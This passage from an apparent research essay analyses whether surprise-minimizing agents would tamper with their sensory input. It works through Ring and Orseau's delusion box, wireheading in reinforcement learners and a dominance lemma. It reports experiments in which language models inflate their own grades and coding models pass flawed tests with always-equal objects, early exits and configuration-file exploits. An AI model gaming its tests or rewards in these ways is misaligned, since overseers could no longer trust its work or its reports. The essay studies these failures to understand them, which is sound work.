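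Researchers tested this on a simulated agent, as a model of how infants come to act on purpose. The agent first learned what its body normally feels like. When the researchers put a sticker on its left arm, the sensation did not match what it had learned, and it reached for the sticker with its right hand. They had not given it a reward for touching stickers or a goal involving them.

This partly answers Sun and Firestone, who asked where such useful expectations would come from. At least one can come from ordinary experience, and it produces a specific action that an observer can check. But the expectation is about how the arm feels, so numbing the skin under the sticker would remove the mismatch in touch just as well as peeling the sticker off. The agent might also get used to the sticker after wearing it long enough for the density to include it.

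## Replacing inputs: Ring and Orseau's delusion box

The agents in those experiments could hide from an observation or change what they were observing, but they could not rewrite the observation. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave imaginary agents that power through a "delusion box". They argued that an agent would use the box if it sought reward, had a goal about its observations, or tried to predict its observations correctly. A knowledge-seeking agent, they argued, would mostly leave it alone. Minimizing surprise is much like trying to predict correctly, so their argument suggests that a surprise minimizer would also use the box, though the two aims are not identical.

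### A universal agent with a box

All four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program. It starts with every program that could be turning its actions into its observations, and discards a program when its output disagrees with what AIXI has observed. A program q that is |q| bits long has a prior weight of 2^−|q|, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the prior weight. To choose an action, AIXI computes how each remaining program would respond to each possible action and averages the results by weight.

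Ring and Orseau use an agent that no computer could run, because only such an agent is sure to find the best strategy. If it deludes itself, they can rule out a lack of intelligence as the reason.

Let h be the history of actions and observations so far, and ρ(h) the total prior weight of the programs consistent with it. The agent takes the action a with the highest value v(ha), where

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

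v(h) = w(t, |h|) u(h) + max_a v(ha)

The first line averages over the observations that might follow the action. The second adds the utility u of the history at that point to the value of the best next action. The horizon function w determines how much a future step counts when the agent plans at time t. Ring and Orseau let ρ be any suitable prior and change only u and w to get their four agents.

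They then split the environment into an inner environment, which contains everything the designers care about, and the box. The inner environment produces a true observation e, and the agent receives

o = d(e)

where d is a program that the agent writes. Each action therefore has two parts, an ordinary action on the inner environment and a program for the box. At the start d is the identity function, so the agent receives the truth.

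Using the box to replace observations is tampering by the strict definition. If p(e | s′) is the chance that state s′ produces the true observation e, the agent's observation kernel becomes

O(o | s′, a) = Σ p(e | s′), summed over every e for which d(e) = o

A program that outputs "warm" whatever e is gives the same kernel as the candle.

Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any shortcut by which an agent gets high utility in a way its designers did not intend. They do not expect anyone to build the box itself. They mention a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, which soon learns to do both by turning in circles. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a less artificial version, in which the delusion function is part of the state of the world and the agent changes it through ordinary actions, for example by modifying its reward sensor to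 always report 1.

### Four utility functions

| Agent | Utility of a history | Weight of future steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Equal for the next m steps, then zero |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for the next m steps, then zero |
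| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which is higher when fewer possible worlds remain | Only the step m steps ahead counts |

The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make its history as improbable as possible under its prior, because an improbable history rules out many possible worlds.

None of these utility functions includes the true observation e. They all depend on the box's output, yet the knowledge-seeker behaves differently from the others.

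### Reward and goals

Statement 1 says that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. Let P(DB) be the probability that the agent gives to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward that it expects without using one. If the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1, it receives 1 at every step if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not, so its value per step is at least P(DB). If it ignores the box, it receives r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not. That comes to at most

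P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄)

The box is sure to be the better choice once P(DB) exceeds this amount, which happens when

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

Suppose the agent from the cold room receives a reward of 1 for a "warm" reading and 0 for "cold". If it keeps a fire going half the time, then r̄ = 0.5 and the threshold is 0.67. If the fire never goes out, r̄ = 0.9, because the thermometer is wrong one time in ten, and the threshold rises to 0.91. The better an agent does its job, the more confident it must be before it gives the job up, but the threshold reaches 1 only if doing the job earns the maximum reward every time.

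The derivation of these thresholds favors honest work by assuming that an agent gets nothing if it tries to use a box that does not exist, and the maximum if it works honestly in a world without a box. If trying carried no penalty, the agent would earn r̄ in a world without a box either way. Trying the box would then be worth P(DB) + (1 − P(DB)) r̄, which is more than r̄ for any P(DB) above zero.

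*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on software versions of AIXI-like agents, simulates the same choice on a small grid. The agent searches for a tile that dispenses a reward of 100. Another tile lets it modify its own sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10^16. The agent searches normally until the sensor tile is within the six steps it can plan ahead, then goes straight there. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action yields the same enormous reward. The simulation is more an illustration than a test, because the agent could head for a tile it had never visited only if it already had a model of what the tile does.

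Statement 2 makes the same claim about the goal-seeking agent, but here the agent uses the box because it is faster, and utility halves with each step. Suppose the goal is to see three "warm" readings in a row. The box can supply them in three steps, whereas finding wood, lighting a fire and waiting might take eight. The box is then worth at least P(DB) · 2⁻³ and the fire at most 2⁻⁸, so the agent uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁵, or about 0.03. In general, the threshold is 2 to the power of the number of steps needed with the box minus the number needed without it. If lighting the fire also took three steps, the threshold would be 1, and the argument would not show that the agent prefers the box.

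### Why the prediction-seeker writes itself a predictable sequence

The prediction-seeking agent predicts whichever observation has the most weight among the remaining programs. When it is wrong, it discards programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. It can therefore make only about −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it learns to predict a world q. This limit is low for simple worlds and rises with complexity.

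Suppose the agent's actual world has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while all the worlds that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰. The agent will make about ten errors before it is convinced that some kind of box exists, but it may make up to a thousand before it learns everything else about the world. It will therefore learn about the box long before it can predict other things, such as the weather.

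At that point, observing the rest of the world can only add prediction errors. Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 3 that the agent will switch to the box as soon as the worlds with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight. It programs the box to output something trivial, such as endless zeros, and always predicts correctly because it chose the sequence.

By this count, the agent avoids at most about 990 errors. If the world is a deterministic program, an honest agent eventually learns it and stops making mistakes too, so the box gives no further advantage. But a noisy sensor never becomes fully predictable. In a room that stays warm, an honest predictor with the old thermometer is wrong about one time in ten no matter how long it observes, while a predictor with the box is never wrong.

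The prediction-seeking agent also loses more information by using the box than the reinforcement-learning agent does. It has to replace its entire observation, because any part it leaves unchanged could surprise it. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only the reward and can let the rest of the observation through. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and receive information.

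### Why the knowledge-seeker gains nothing lasting

If a knowledge-seeking agent could be in any of 2,048 equally likely worlds, half of which contain a delusion box, it learns something by trying the box. If the output changes as programmed, the agent can rule out the 1,024 worlds without one.

If the agent uses the box again to output zeros, it learns nothing, because all 1,024 remaining worlds would output zeros. A program that outputs the digits of π makes the inputs look varied, but the agent still learns nothing, because every world with a box would output the same digits. If the agent instead lets true observations through, and each one rules out half of the remaining worlds, ten observations identify the actual world.

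This is the reasoning behind Statement 4. If the agent blocks the inner environment, ρ(h) cannot fall below the combined weight of all the worlds with a box, whereas true observations can reduce it towards the weight of the one real world. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box".

The word "consistently" allows for an occasional trial, but the argument also has a larger gap. A program that swaps "warm" and "cold", like the swapped labels on the thermometer, loses no information, so a knowledge-seeker has no reason to avoid it. A pure knowledge-seeker has no reason to want the program either, since it doesn't prefer "warm", but one that also had preferences about its readings would have a reason to want it.

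The argument also depends on the box being unable to produce random output. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives this as a condition for the knowledge-seeker to choose true observations. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al.) later introduced a version of the knowledge-seeker that does not count noise as information.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

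So far the agents have been immortal, and lose nothing by ignoring the world. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau make them mortal. The agent's code is now stored in the inner environment, which can read and change it, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is stored there. Each action now has a third part, a proposed next version of the agent's code. Ring and Orseau count an agent as dead when it loses the code that was pursuing its utility function.

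The idea comes from their companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), where the environment could read the agent's code but not change it. That paper introduced the "Simpleton Gambit", which the Alignment Forum's entry *simpleton gambit* describes as an offer of extremely high reward to an agent if it makes itself unable to do anything except a default action. A utility maximizer would accept, and would do very badly if it had misunderstood the offer.

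For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 if not. It learns about the world when doing so helps it avoid danger, but it may stop exploring. They describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns this a high enough probability, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the danger had passed.

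According to Statement 6, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a box behaves exactly like the survival agent. The argument covers a special case in which the agent's code can change only by being replaced with a simpleton that always sets the box to output 0. While the original code is running, the agent programs the box to give it a reward of 1. If the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0. Reward therefore matches survival at every step, so maximizing one maximizes the other.

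A reward agent with a delusion box can fake its rewards and still protect itself, which weakens a common defense of surprise minimization, that an organism that faked its inputs would die. The box solves the agent's reward problem for good, so all it has left to do is stay alive to keep receiving the reward, and it still gets true information about threats. If starving meant losing its code, the agent would not starve in front of a fake meal, and it would fail only at the task its designers gave it.

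But the result depends on how the rewards are scaled. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as receiving no more observations, and show that an AIXI-like agent treats this as a reward of zero from then on. If such an agent knows its environment, it avoids certain death when its rewards are never negative, but seeks death if someone subtracts a constant that makes them all negative. They also prove that AIXI, which has to learn its environment, becomes ever more confident that it will survive on its present course, whatever the true risk. This is a reason to doubt, where survival is concerned, Ring and Orseau's assumption that learning agents will come to behave like fully informed ones.

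Using the box is riskier for the goal-seeker than for the reward agent, because the goal-seeker generally has to replace true observations with ones that satisfy its goal, and then it cannot see danger coming. It might first seek safety, which Ring and Orseau say it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If reaching the goal without the box is no more dangerous, it might not use the box.

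Ring and Orseau call the prediction-seeker's problem a "cruel dilemma". Their special case again uses a simpleton, but this one passes the inner environment's observations straight through, which leads to many prediction errors. The agent therefore wants to survive. To survive it needs information about the world, but it might fail to predict any observation that is informative. They think the agent will probably still find the box appealing.

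The dilemma is milder if the agent uses the box as a filter. It could program the box to output "danger" when the true observation shows a threat and "safe" otherwise. Suppose that threats appear at one step in a hundred, that one threat in ten destroys an agent that ignores it, and that an agent that sees a threat always escapes. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that sees only zeros can expect to make about 630 correct predictions before its destruction, assuming it makes none afterwards. An agent with the alarm is right about 990 times and wrong about ten times. The agent would therefore choose the alarm, and would know almost nothing about the world except whether it faced a threat.

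The knowledge-seeker also has to stay alive, and the threat of death makes it more cautious. But according to Statement 7, it does not become a survival agent, because survival alone does not satisfy it. It must also observe something new to gain knowledge.

### How much the argument establishes

Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" more often than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments "are not complete proofs". The algebra for the reward agent holds if one accepts the set-up. The argument for the prediction-seeker is looser, because Ring and Orseau compare numbers of errors without calculating the value of each plan, and they don't derive their claim that the agent switches when the box worlds hold half the weight. Their argument is therefore more convincing about whether this agent would switch than about when.

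Statement 4 has a different weakness, which is that it covers only an optimal agent that already knows the true environment when it plans. This agent uses its prior only to measure how much its observations would have ruled out. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect similar behaviour from an agent that has to learn. Orseau partly fills this gap in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* by proving that a learning knowledge-seeker becomes optimal in the long run for some horizon functions. Such an agent could still make mistakes early on, including wasting time in the box.

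The agent must also believe that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that it has explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as their argument requires, but agents do not always explore enough. In another *AIXIjs* experiment, an agent started with the belief that the squares next to it were probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner, so it stayed there for the entire run and never found out that there were no traps. Such an agent would not find a delusion box either, but it would not do anything useful.

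Finally, the box takes no effort to use, works perfectly and lasts forever. The agent can write any program for it, and nothing in the inner environment can interfere. The candle had limits that the box lacks. Such limits reduce the reward from tampering below 1, which shrinks its advantage over honest work. For a powerful agent, though, the assumption of a perfect box may become more realistic over time, because the abilities that help it control its surroundings also help it control its sensors.

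Despite these gaps, the paper explains that three of the agents are vulnerable because their utility depends on observations they can produce themselves. Hibbard responded by defining utility over the agent's learned model of the environment instead.

### Which of the four a self-evidencing agent resembles

Writers on active inference sometimes describe agents in ways that would also fit an agent using the delusion box. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) says that agents predict how they will behave and then check those predictions against sensory samples, gathering evidence for their own behaviour. In effect, they "author their own sensorium". It compares this to the way animals shape their surroundings to suit themselves, as when a beaver builds a dam. An agent with a delusion box could have the sensations a dam would produce without building one.

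Whether a surprise-minimizing agent would want to use the delusion box depends on where its expectations come from. An agent with a freely learned model, such as SMiRL, is closest to the prediction-seeker. The prediction-seeker is scored on correct predictions, while surprisal also depends on how confident the agent was. A constant stream is ideal for both, because every prediction is correct and surprisal falls towards zero. The agent has no preference about what the stream contains, except that switching to a familiar reading causes less surprise. After eight "cold" readings out of ten, SMiRL would do best to set the box to "cold".

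Scoring an agent on surprisal can also remove its incentive to survive. The prediction-seeker scores 1 for each correct prediction, so it gains by living longer. An agent whose score is the sum of its negative surprisal can never score above zero when its readings are discrete. If it also counts death as zero, as AIXI does in the analysis by Martin and colleagues, even perfect prediction inside the box is no better than dying. A designer can prevent this by making death very improbable under the agent's prior preferences, but the agent then has expectations that experience cannot revise.

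An agent with fixed expectations about its observations is more like the goal-seeker. Buckley and colleagues treat such expectations as the organism's desires, and *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) describes an active inference agent as looking for plans that it expects to produce its preferred observations. Such an agent would program the box to output "warm" rather than settle for a run of zeros.

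The surprise-minimizing agent expects warmth at every step, so unlike Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, it does not finish when it reaches its goal. If it cares only about the surprisal of its "warm" and "cold" readings and cannot die, it ranks its plans exactly as the reward agent does with rewards of 1 for warm and 0 for cold. The thresholds of 0.67 and 0.91 then apply to it unchanged.

Some agents fall in between. Kim and colleagues built one that learned its preference from experience. With a delusion box, it could play back the usual sensations from its arm and leave the sticker where it was.

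An agent behaves like the prediction-seeker only if it chooses actions in order to be right about its future inputs. Reducing prediction error in perception is not enough, because an agent can use prediction error to form accurate beliefs and then plan for a different goal.

Active inference agents that plan with expected free energy also value information, which makes them partly knowledge-seekers. A box that always outputs "warm" satisfies a preference for warmth but provides no information about the room. The knowledge-seeker in Statement 4 values only information, so it turns the box off. An active inference agent with both motives has to trade satisfying its preference against gaining information.

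It may not face that trade-off often. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that AIXI's decision rule is equivalent to minimizing expected free energy, and so already includes a drive to reduce uncertainty. They get this result by converting the value of each action into a probability, so that the actions with the highest expected reward become the most probable. If they and Statement 1 are both right about AIXI, an agent can be curious in this sense and still use the box. The two claims are compatible because a reward agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone. An active inference agent that has preferences about its thermometer but none about the view from its window could do the same, fixing the reading at "warm" while it keeps learning about the world through the window.

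## Wireheading in reinforcement learners, and how far the argument carries over

Laboratory rats have had something close to Ring and Orseau's imaginary box. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a button. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats quickly became addicted to pressing it and forgot to eat and sleep. The term "wireheading" comes from this experiment, and AI researchers now use it for any agent that takes control of its reward signal.

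Most of the argument that reward-maximizing agents would tamper with their own sensory evidence still holds if surprisal replaces reward. But it assumes that the agent chooses its actions to improve its score, which trained agents may not do.

### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. It can change the reward function or its output, as the rats did with the electrode. It can also leave the function alone and feed it false information, which they call RF-input (reward function input) tampering. Their example is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

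A surprise minimizer can also alter either its counterpart to the reward function, ln p(o), or the input to that function. It alters the function when it changes p by revising what it expects or how far it trusts a sensor. It can alter the input by, for example, holding a candle to a thermometer.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In the version with tampering, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's view of the goal area, whether or not they are real. The agent adds a fake diamond to its own view each time it visits a certain tile. The fake diamonds stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens.

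The agent can do the task by just stepping up, stepping right and stopping. But it gets the most reward by returning to the special tile until all four tiles in its view show diamonds, and then walking to the goal area.

There are two causal paths from the agent's action to its reward:

action → state of the grid → observation → reward

action → relation between grid and observation → observation → reward

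An agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of this kind, so without the lower path it would have no such reason to tamper with its input. But an arrow in these diagrams marks only a possible influence, and tampering may not increase reward even when the lower path exists. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard reinforcement learner *may* have tampering as an instrumental goal. Both paths remain if surprisal replaces reward as the last item.

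The fake diamonds also cover part of what the agent needs to see to find its way, which gives it some reason to leave its observations alone. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could fool that camera and keep a clear view for itself. A surprise minimizer's score depends on the agent's own observations, so it cannot as easily tamper with the input to its score while keeping a clear view.

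### A case where tampering always wins

Africa and Ting give conditions under which tampering certainly pays. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. They assume that

- a tampering action, a_w, has an expected reward of 1 whatever the state of the world;
- every honest action has an expected reward of at most r_task, which is below 1;
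- the agent can take a_w in every state.

The proof is short. If the agent tampers at every step, it receives

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

No plan can earn more than this, because no step can pay more than 1. Now suppose that the agent takes one honest action and then does whatever is best. It gets at most r_task for the honest step and at most γ / (1 − γ) for everything after it. The difference in value is therefore at least

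1 / (1 − γ) − r_task − γ / (1 − γ) = 1 − r_task

which is positive. This is the cost of one honest step, after which the agent may go back to tampering. An agent that stayed honest for good would lose at least (1 − r_task) / (1 − γ).

The reward agent in the cold room earns 0.9 per step on average by keeping the fire going, so r_task is 0.9 and the agent forgoes at least 0.1 on each step without tampering. With γ = 0.99, an agent that never tampers forgoes at least 10 out of a possible 100 in discounted reward.

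Ring and Orseau's reward agent would tamper only if it was confident enough that a box existed. Africa and Ting's agent knows that the tampering action exists, works perfectly and will stay available, so it tampers however small the gain. This result depends mostly on those assumptions, and at least one of them would no longer hold if tampering could fail or if somebody might notice and switch the agent off.

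### The lemma for surprisal

This agent becomes a surprise minimizer if its reward for each reading o is ln p(o), with p fixed in advance. The best reading is then the one with the highest probability under the model, p_max. Suppose that a_w always produces this reading, and that every honest action has an expected surprisal at least δ higher, where δ > 0. The same proof then shows that constant tampering yields a total discounted reward of ln p_max / (1 − γ), that no plan can do better, and that one honest step reduces expected reward by at least δ.

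The rewards no longer have a lower limit, because surprisal grows without limit as readings become less probable. This does not affect the proof, which uses only the upper limit.

For the thermometer, "warm" has a surprisal of 0.20, and the fire gives an average of 0.35, so δ is 0.15. The whole gap comes from the one reading in ten that is wrong. If the thermometer were perfect and the room stayed warm, honest actions could reach the top score, δ would be 0, and the lemma would give the agent no reason to prefer the candle.

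More generally, δ is positive when honest readings keep varying and the agent considers some of them less likely than others. A reward designer can give the maximum reward for any temperature from 19 to 22 degrees, but a surprise minimizer treats those temperatures alike only if its model gives them equal probability. The agent that expected nine equally likely daylight scenes had such a model, so a photograph of one scene did not reduce its surprise.

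The lemma also assumes that a single action can fix everything the agent observes. Suppose the agent can feel its own skin as well as read the dial. In a warm room it feels comfortable nine times in ten, in a cold room it shivers nine times in ten, and these errors are independent of the thermometer's. Its model then gives a probability of 0.73 to "warm" with comfort and 0.09 to each of the three other combinations. Starting in a cold room, its options are:

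| What the agent does | Average surprisal per step |
| --- | --- |
| Waits | 2.39 |
| Holds the candle to the thermometer | 2.20 |
| Lights a fire | 0.71 |
| Lights a fire and also uses the candle | 0.52 |

With a second sensor that the agent can't rig, the candle alone does far worse than the fire, assuming the fire has already warmed the room. But the agent does best if it warms the room and also rigs the thermometer, because the candle removes the dial's remaining errors. The second sensor therefore gets the room heated but doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the thermometer.

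The agent in the lemma also has preferences about readings and places no value on information. The ranking could reverse if the agent had preferences about the room itself or a strong enough desire to learn about it.

Finally, the lemma requires the model p to stay fixed, whereas an agent like SMiRL keeps refitting it. With continuous readings, the score may then have no maximum. If an agent fits a normal distribution to an almost constant input, the distribution narrows and the log density at its peak rises without limit. Such an agent has more to gain from a frozen sensor than the lemma implies.

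### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested their prediction on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which had to label film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. The researchers trained each model for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples of a task, under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines its reward? |
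| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

In the selfgrade condition, a model can earn the full reward with any answer by giving itself a 1. On summarization, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was measured with ROUGE, which scores how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20 for Llama.

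The honest condition helps separate tampering from ordinary overconfidence. Its models used the same prompts and also graded themselves, but the grades did not affect their reward. On summarization, they still overrated their answers by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when the grades set the reward. The incentive therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation.

The inflation was smaller where the right answer was clear, at about 0.20 for film reviews in the selfgrade condition. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that models may treat tampering and the task as separate sources of reward. But self-grades were the only reward in this set-up, so Mistral had no incentive to get its sums right. It may simply have kept its arithmetic skill through training.

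These models are small, and a grade is unusually easy to tamper with. The model has to produce one anyway, so it will produce some high grades by chance, and training will reinforce them without the model having to discover a mechanism or make a plan.

### An agent that fails although tampering is not worth it

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents on a signal that is much closer to surprisal. Each agent needs to explore, pick things up and open doors. Each need h_k lies between 0 and 1 and grows until the agent relieves it. The agent's drive is D = Σ h_k², and its reward at each step is the fall in D. If an agent expected all its needs to be at zero, with a normal distribution of variance ½ for each, then D would be its surprisal plus a constant. The agents are therefore in effect rewarded for reducing their surprisal about the levels of their own needs.

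The agents also receive a reward for solving a task in a small grid world. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Some agents can also press a button that resets all their needs to zero at once.

The needs start at 0.5 each, so D starts at 0.75. The rewards for relief add up to the starting value of D minus its final value, so an agent can collect at most 0.75 from them in an episode, however often it presses the button. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that on every one, some way of solving the task earned more than 0.75. At the settings where the agents had the button, the best plan he found was to press it once or twice and then solve the task.

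The agents did not find this plan. In DoorKey, only 2 of 80 training runs with the button learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the button and 20 of 20 without it. The behaviour of the agents with the button stayed close to random, whereas the rats had pressed theirs single-mindedly. This is probably because the button relieved the needs so easily that picking up keys and opening doors no longer brought much relief, and the signal stopped guiding the agents towards the goal. In one comparison, agents with only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, but adding the relief signal and the button reduced this to 1 of 20.

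A penalty of 0.1 per button press restored performance on the task in every run, but a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3 of 20 runs. In a simplified grid, an ideal agent gained at most 0.048 from having the button.

The dominance lemma does not apply here, because tampering never earns more reward than the task. So checking that the task earns more does not show that an agent will learn to do it. This setup probably makes the problem look milder than it is for a surprise minimizer, because Metoyer's agents receive a reward once for each fall in D, while a surprise minimizer incurs a penalty for its surprisal at every step. The button would reduce that penalty by 0.75 at each step on which the agent's needs would otherwise have stayed at 0.5.

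### Coding models that learn what the tests accept

The best recent evidence from language models larger than Africa and Ting's comes from programming. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained seven models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on competition problems. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, but the test set was incomplete and a program could interfere with the testing in three ways. The first was to return an object that compares as equal to anything, so any check against the right answer succeeds. The second used an early exit command, and the third used a configuration file that the testing software reads. All three count as tampering by the strict definition because they change how the tests score a program.

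The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. On a complete set of tests, it peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65 per cent of solutions were exploits.

Beigi and colleagues also tracked how well the models could assess their own solutions. The models first got better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the flawed tests would accept it, and then at reasoning about how to exploit the gap between the two. All three abilities rose before exploits became common, and checkpoints that scored high on them but still rarely exploited the tests tended to do so heavily later.

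In one example, a model submitted the always-equal object at training step 40, believing it was a proper solution. At step 140 it submitted the same object again, but acknowledged that this did not solve the problem and would only pass the tests. When the researchers blocked some exploits, the models switched to the remaining ones. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the exploits largely stopped, though the models could still reason about them. Exploitation came back quickly once the flawed reward returned.

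Removing the directions that correspond to knowledge of the grader from a model's activations reduced the exploits and left its coding ability mostly intact. This is good evidence that such knowledge contributes to tampering, but weaker evidence that the model wants a high grade, since training had rewarded the exploits themselves. Metoyer cites a more direct case from Denison and colleagues, who found that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward.

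### Whether a trained agent wants its training signal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known critic of the wireheading argument. His claim, as the LessWrong post *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* puts it, is that reward is not the optimization target. The claim is about what reward does during training. Africa and Ting used a method called REINFORCE, in which each update to the model's parameters is proportional to

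(r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here r is the reward, b is a running average of earlier rewards, and π(a | s) is the probability the model assigned to the action it took. If the reward is above average, the update makes that action more likely in similar situations. The reward sets the size and direction of the update, but the model doesn't have to receive it as an input or represent it.

Suppose a robot earns reward for "warm" readings and, throughout its training, gets them only by lighting fires. Each update strengthens fire-lighting and whatever processing led to it, but never the use of a candle. If the robot later works out that a candle would also produce reward, it will judge that plan by the goals it already has. If those goals are about warm rooms, using the candle wouldn't serve them. The robot would even have a reason to avoid the candle, because the reward would make it more inclined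 to use candles and less inclined to light fires.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host says people tend to imagine a dog that learns tricks for treats and then raids the cupboard. On Turner's view, the host says, training is more like breeding from whichever dog in a litter does the trick best, without any of the dogs ever learning that there was a competition.

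This objection does not apply to AIXI, which calculates the expected reward of each plan before it acts. Turner disputes the inference from "training used this signal" to "the trained agent pursues this signal". That inference is invalid in general, and the lemma cannot justify it, because the lemma describes what an optimal agent would do, not what a learning process produces. Metoyer's agents, for example, neither did the task nor followed the optimal plan.

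The robot is also safe only as long as it has not tried the candle during training. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that an agent with a training cut-off stops learning once deployed, while a continual learner, such as a human, learns and acts at the same time. If the robot keeps learning from its reward and accidentally brushes a candle against the thermometer, the next update will favour doing it again.

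*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the further possibility that an agent with no chance to tamper in training might later think about where its rewards came from and reinterpret them as the output of a particular mechanism, which it could then take over. The theory of reinforcement learning places that mechanism outside the agent's environment, but in practice the computer that stores the rewards is part of that environment. Turner could reply that the robot might understand all this and still prefer warm rooms. The disagreement is then about which goal training is more likely to instil, and the update formula does not settle it.

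### Why an agent might test the candle

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that learns its goal from the rewards it receives. The agent cannot tell from these rewards whether its goal is to obtain the reward signal itself or to bring about what the signal represents. They argue that an advanced agent has a reason to find out.

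In the podcast interview, Cohen explains this with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, one that the reward depends on the number on the box and the other that it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward will follow the paper, so the agent will reject the first hypothesis.

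The test can be worthwhile even for an agent that thinks the camera hypothesis unlikely. Suppose that an agent earns 0.9 per step by honest work and can try the candle for one step. If its reward depends on the reading, the candle pays 1 per step from then on. If its reward depends on the room, the candle pays nothing and the agent goes back to work. With a probability ε that the reading is what counts, and N steps left, trying the candle is better when

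N > 9(1 − ε) / ε

For ε = 0.01, this comes to 891 steps, so an agent with a long future should run the experiment even at odds of a hundred to one.

In the interview, Cohen sets out several assumptions that his argument needs. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its reward, and must value information as a rational planner would. The camera hypothesis must not be far less plausible than the other one. Experiments must require few resources, and lasting control of the reward must be possible. He says the argument fails for a chess program, which can explain all its rewards by the rules of the game. The hypothesis that it runs on a computer on Earth, where someone could alter the score, is so much more complicated that testing it would be a waste of time.

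He replies to Turner that a capable agent in an unfamiliar situation has to learn what counts as success while it acts, as a person playing a new video game does by watching the score. Such an agent treats certain observations as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with those observations whether or not anyone calls them reward. This argument is convincing for agents that keep learning their goals, but weaker for an agent that learned to light fires in training and no longer consults any score.

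In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) had earlier proposed a way to stop the experiment. Their agent considers a set of world-models that together account for most of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst case. With both hypotheses in the set, the worst case for the candle is one step without reward, so the agent never tries it, however large N is. They call this argument informal and recommend holding reassuring arguments to a higher standard of rigour than worrying ones.

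### What this means for surprise minimizers

How far Turner's objection applies to a surprise minimizer depends on how the agent chooses its actions. SMiRL learns its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, so in Tetris it may have learned only to clear rows. A trained SMiRL agent that discovered a way to freeze the screen might have no tendency to use it, because its habits would be those that lowered surprisal in training.

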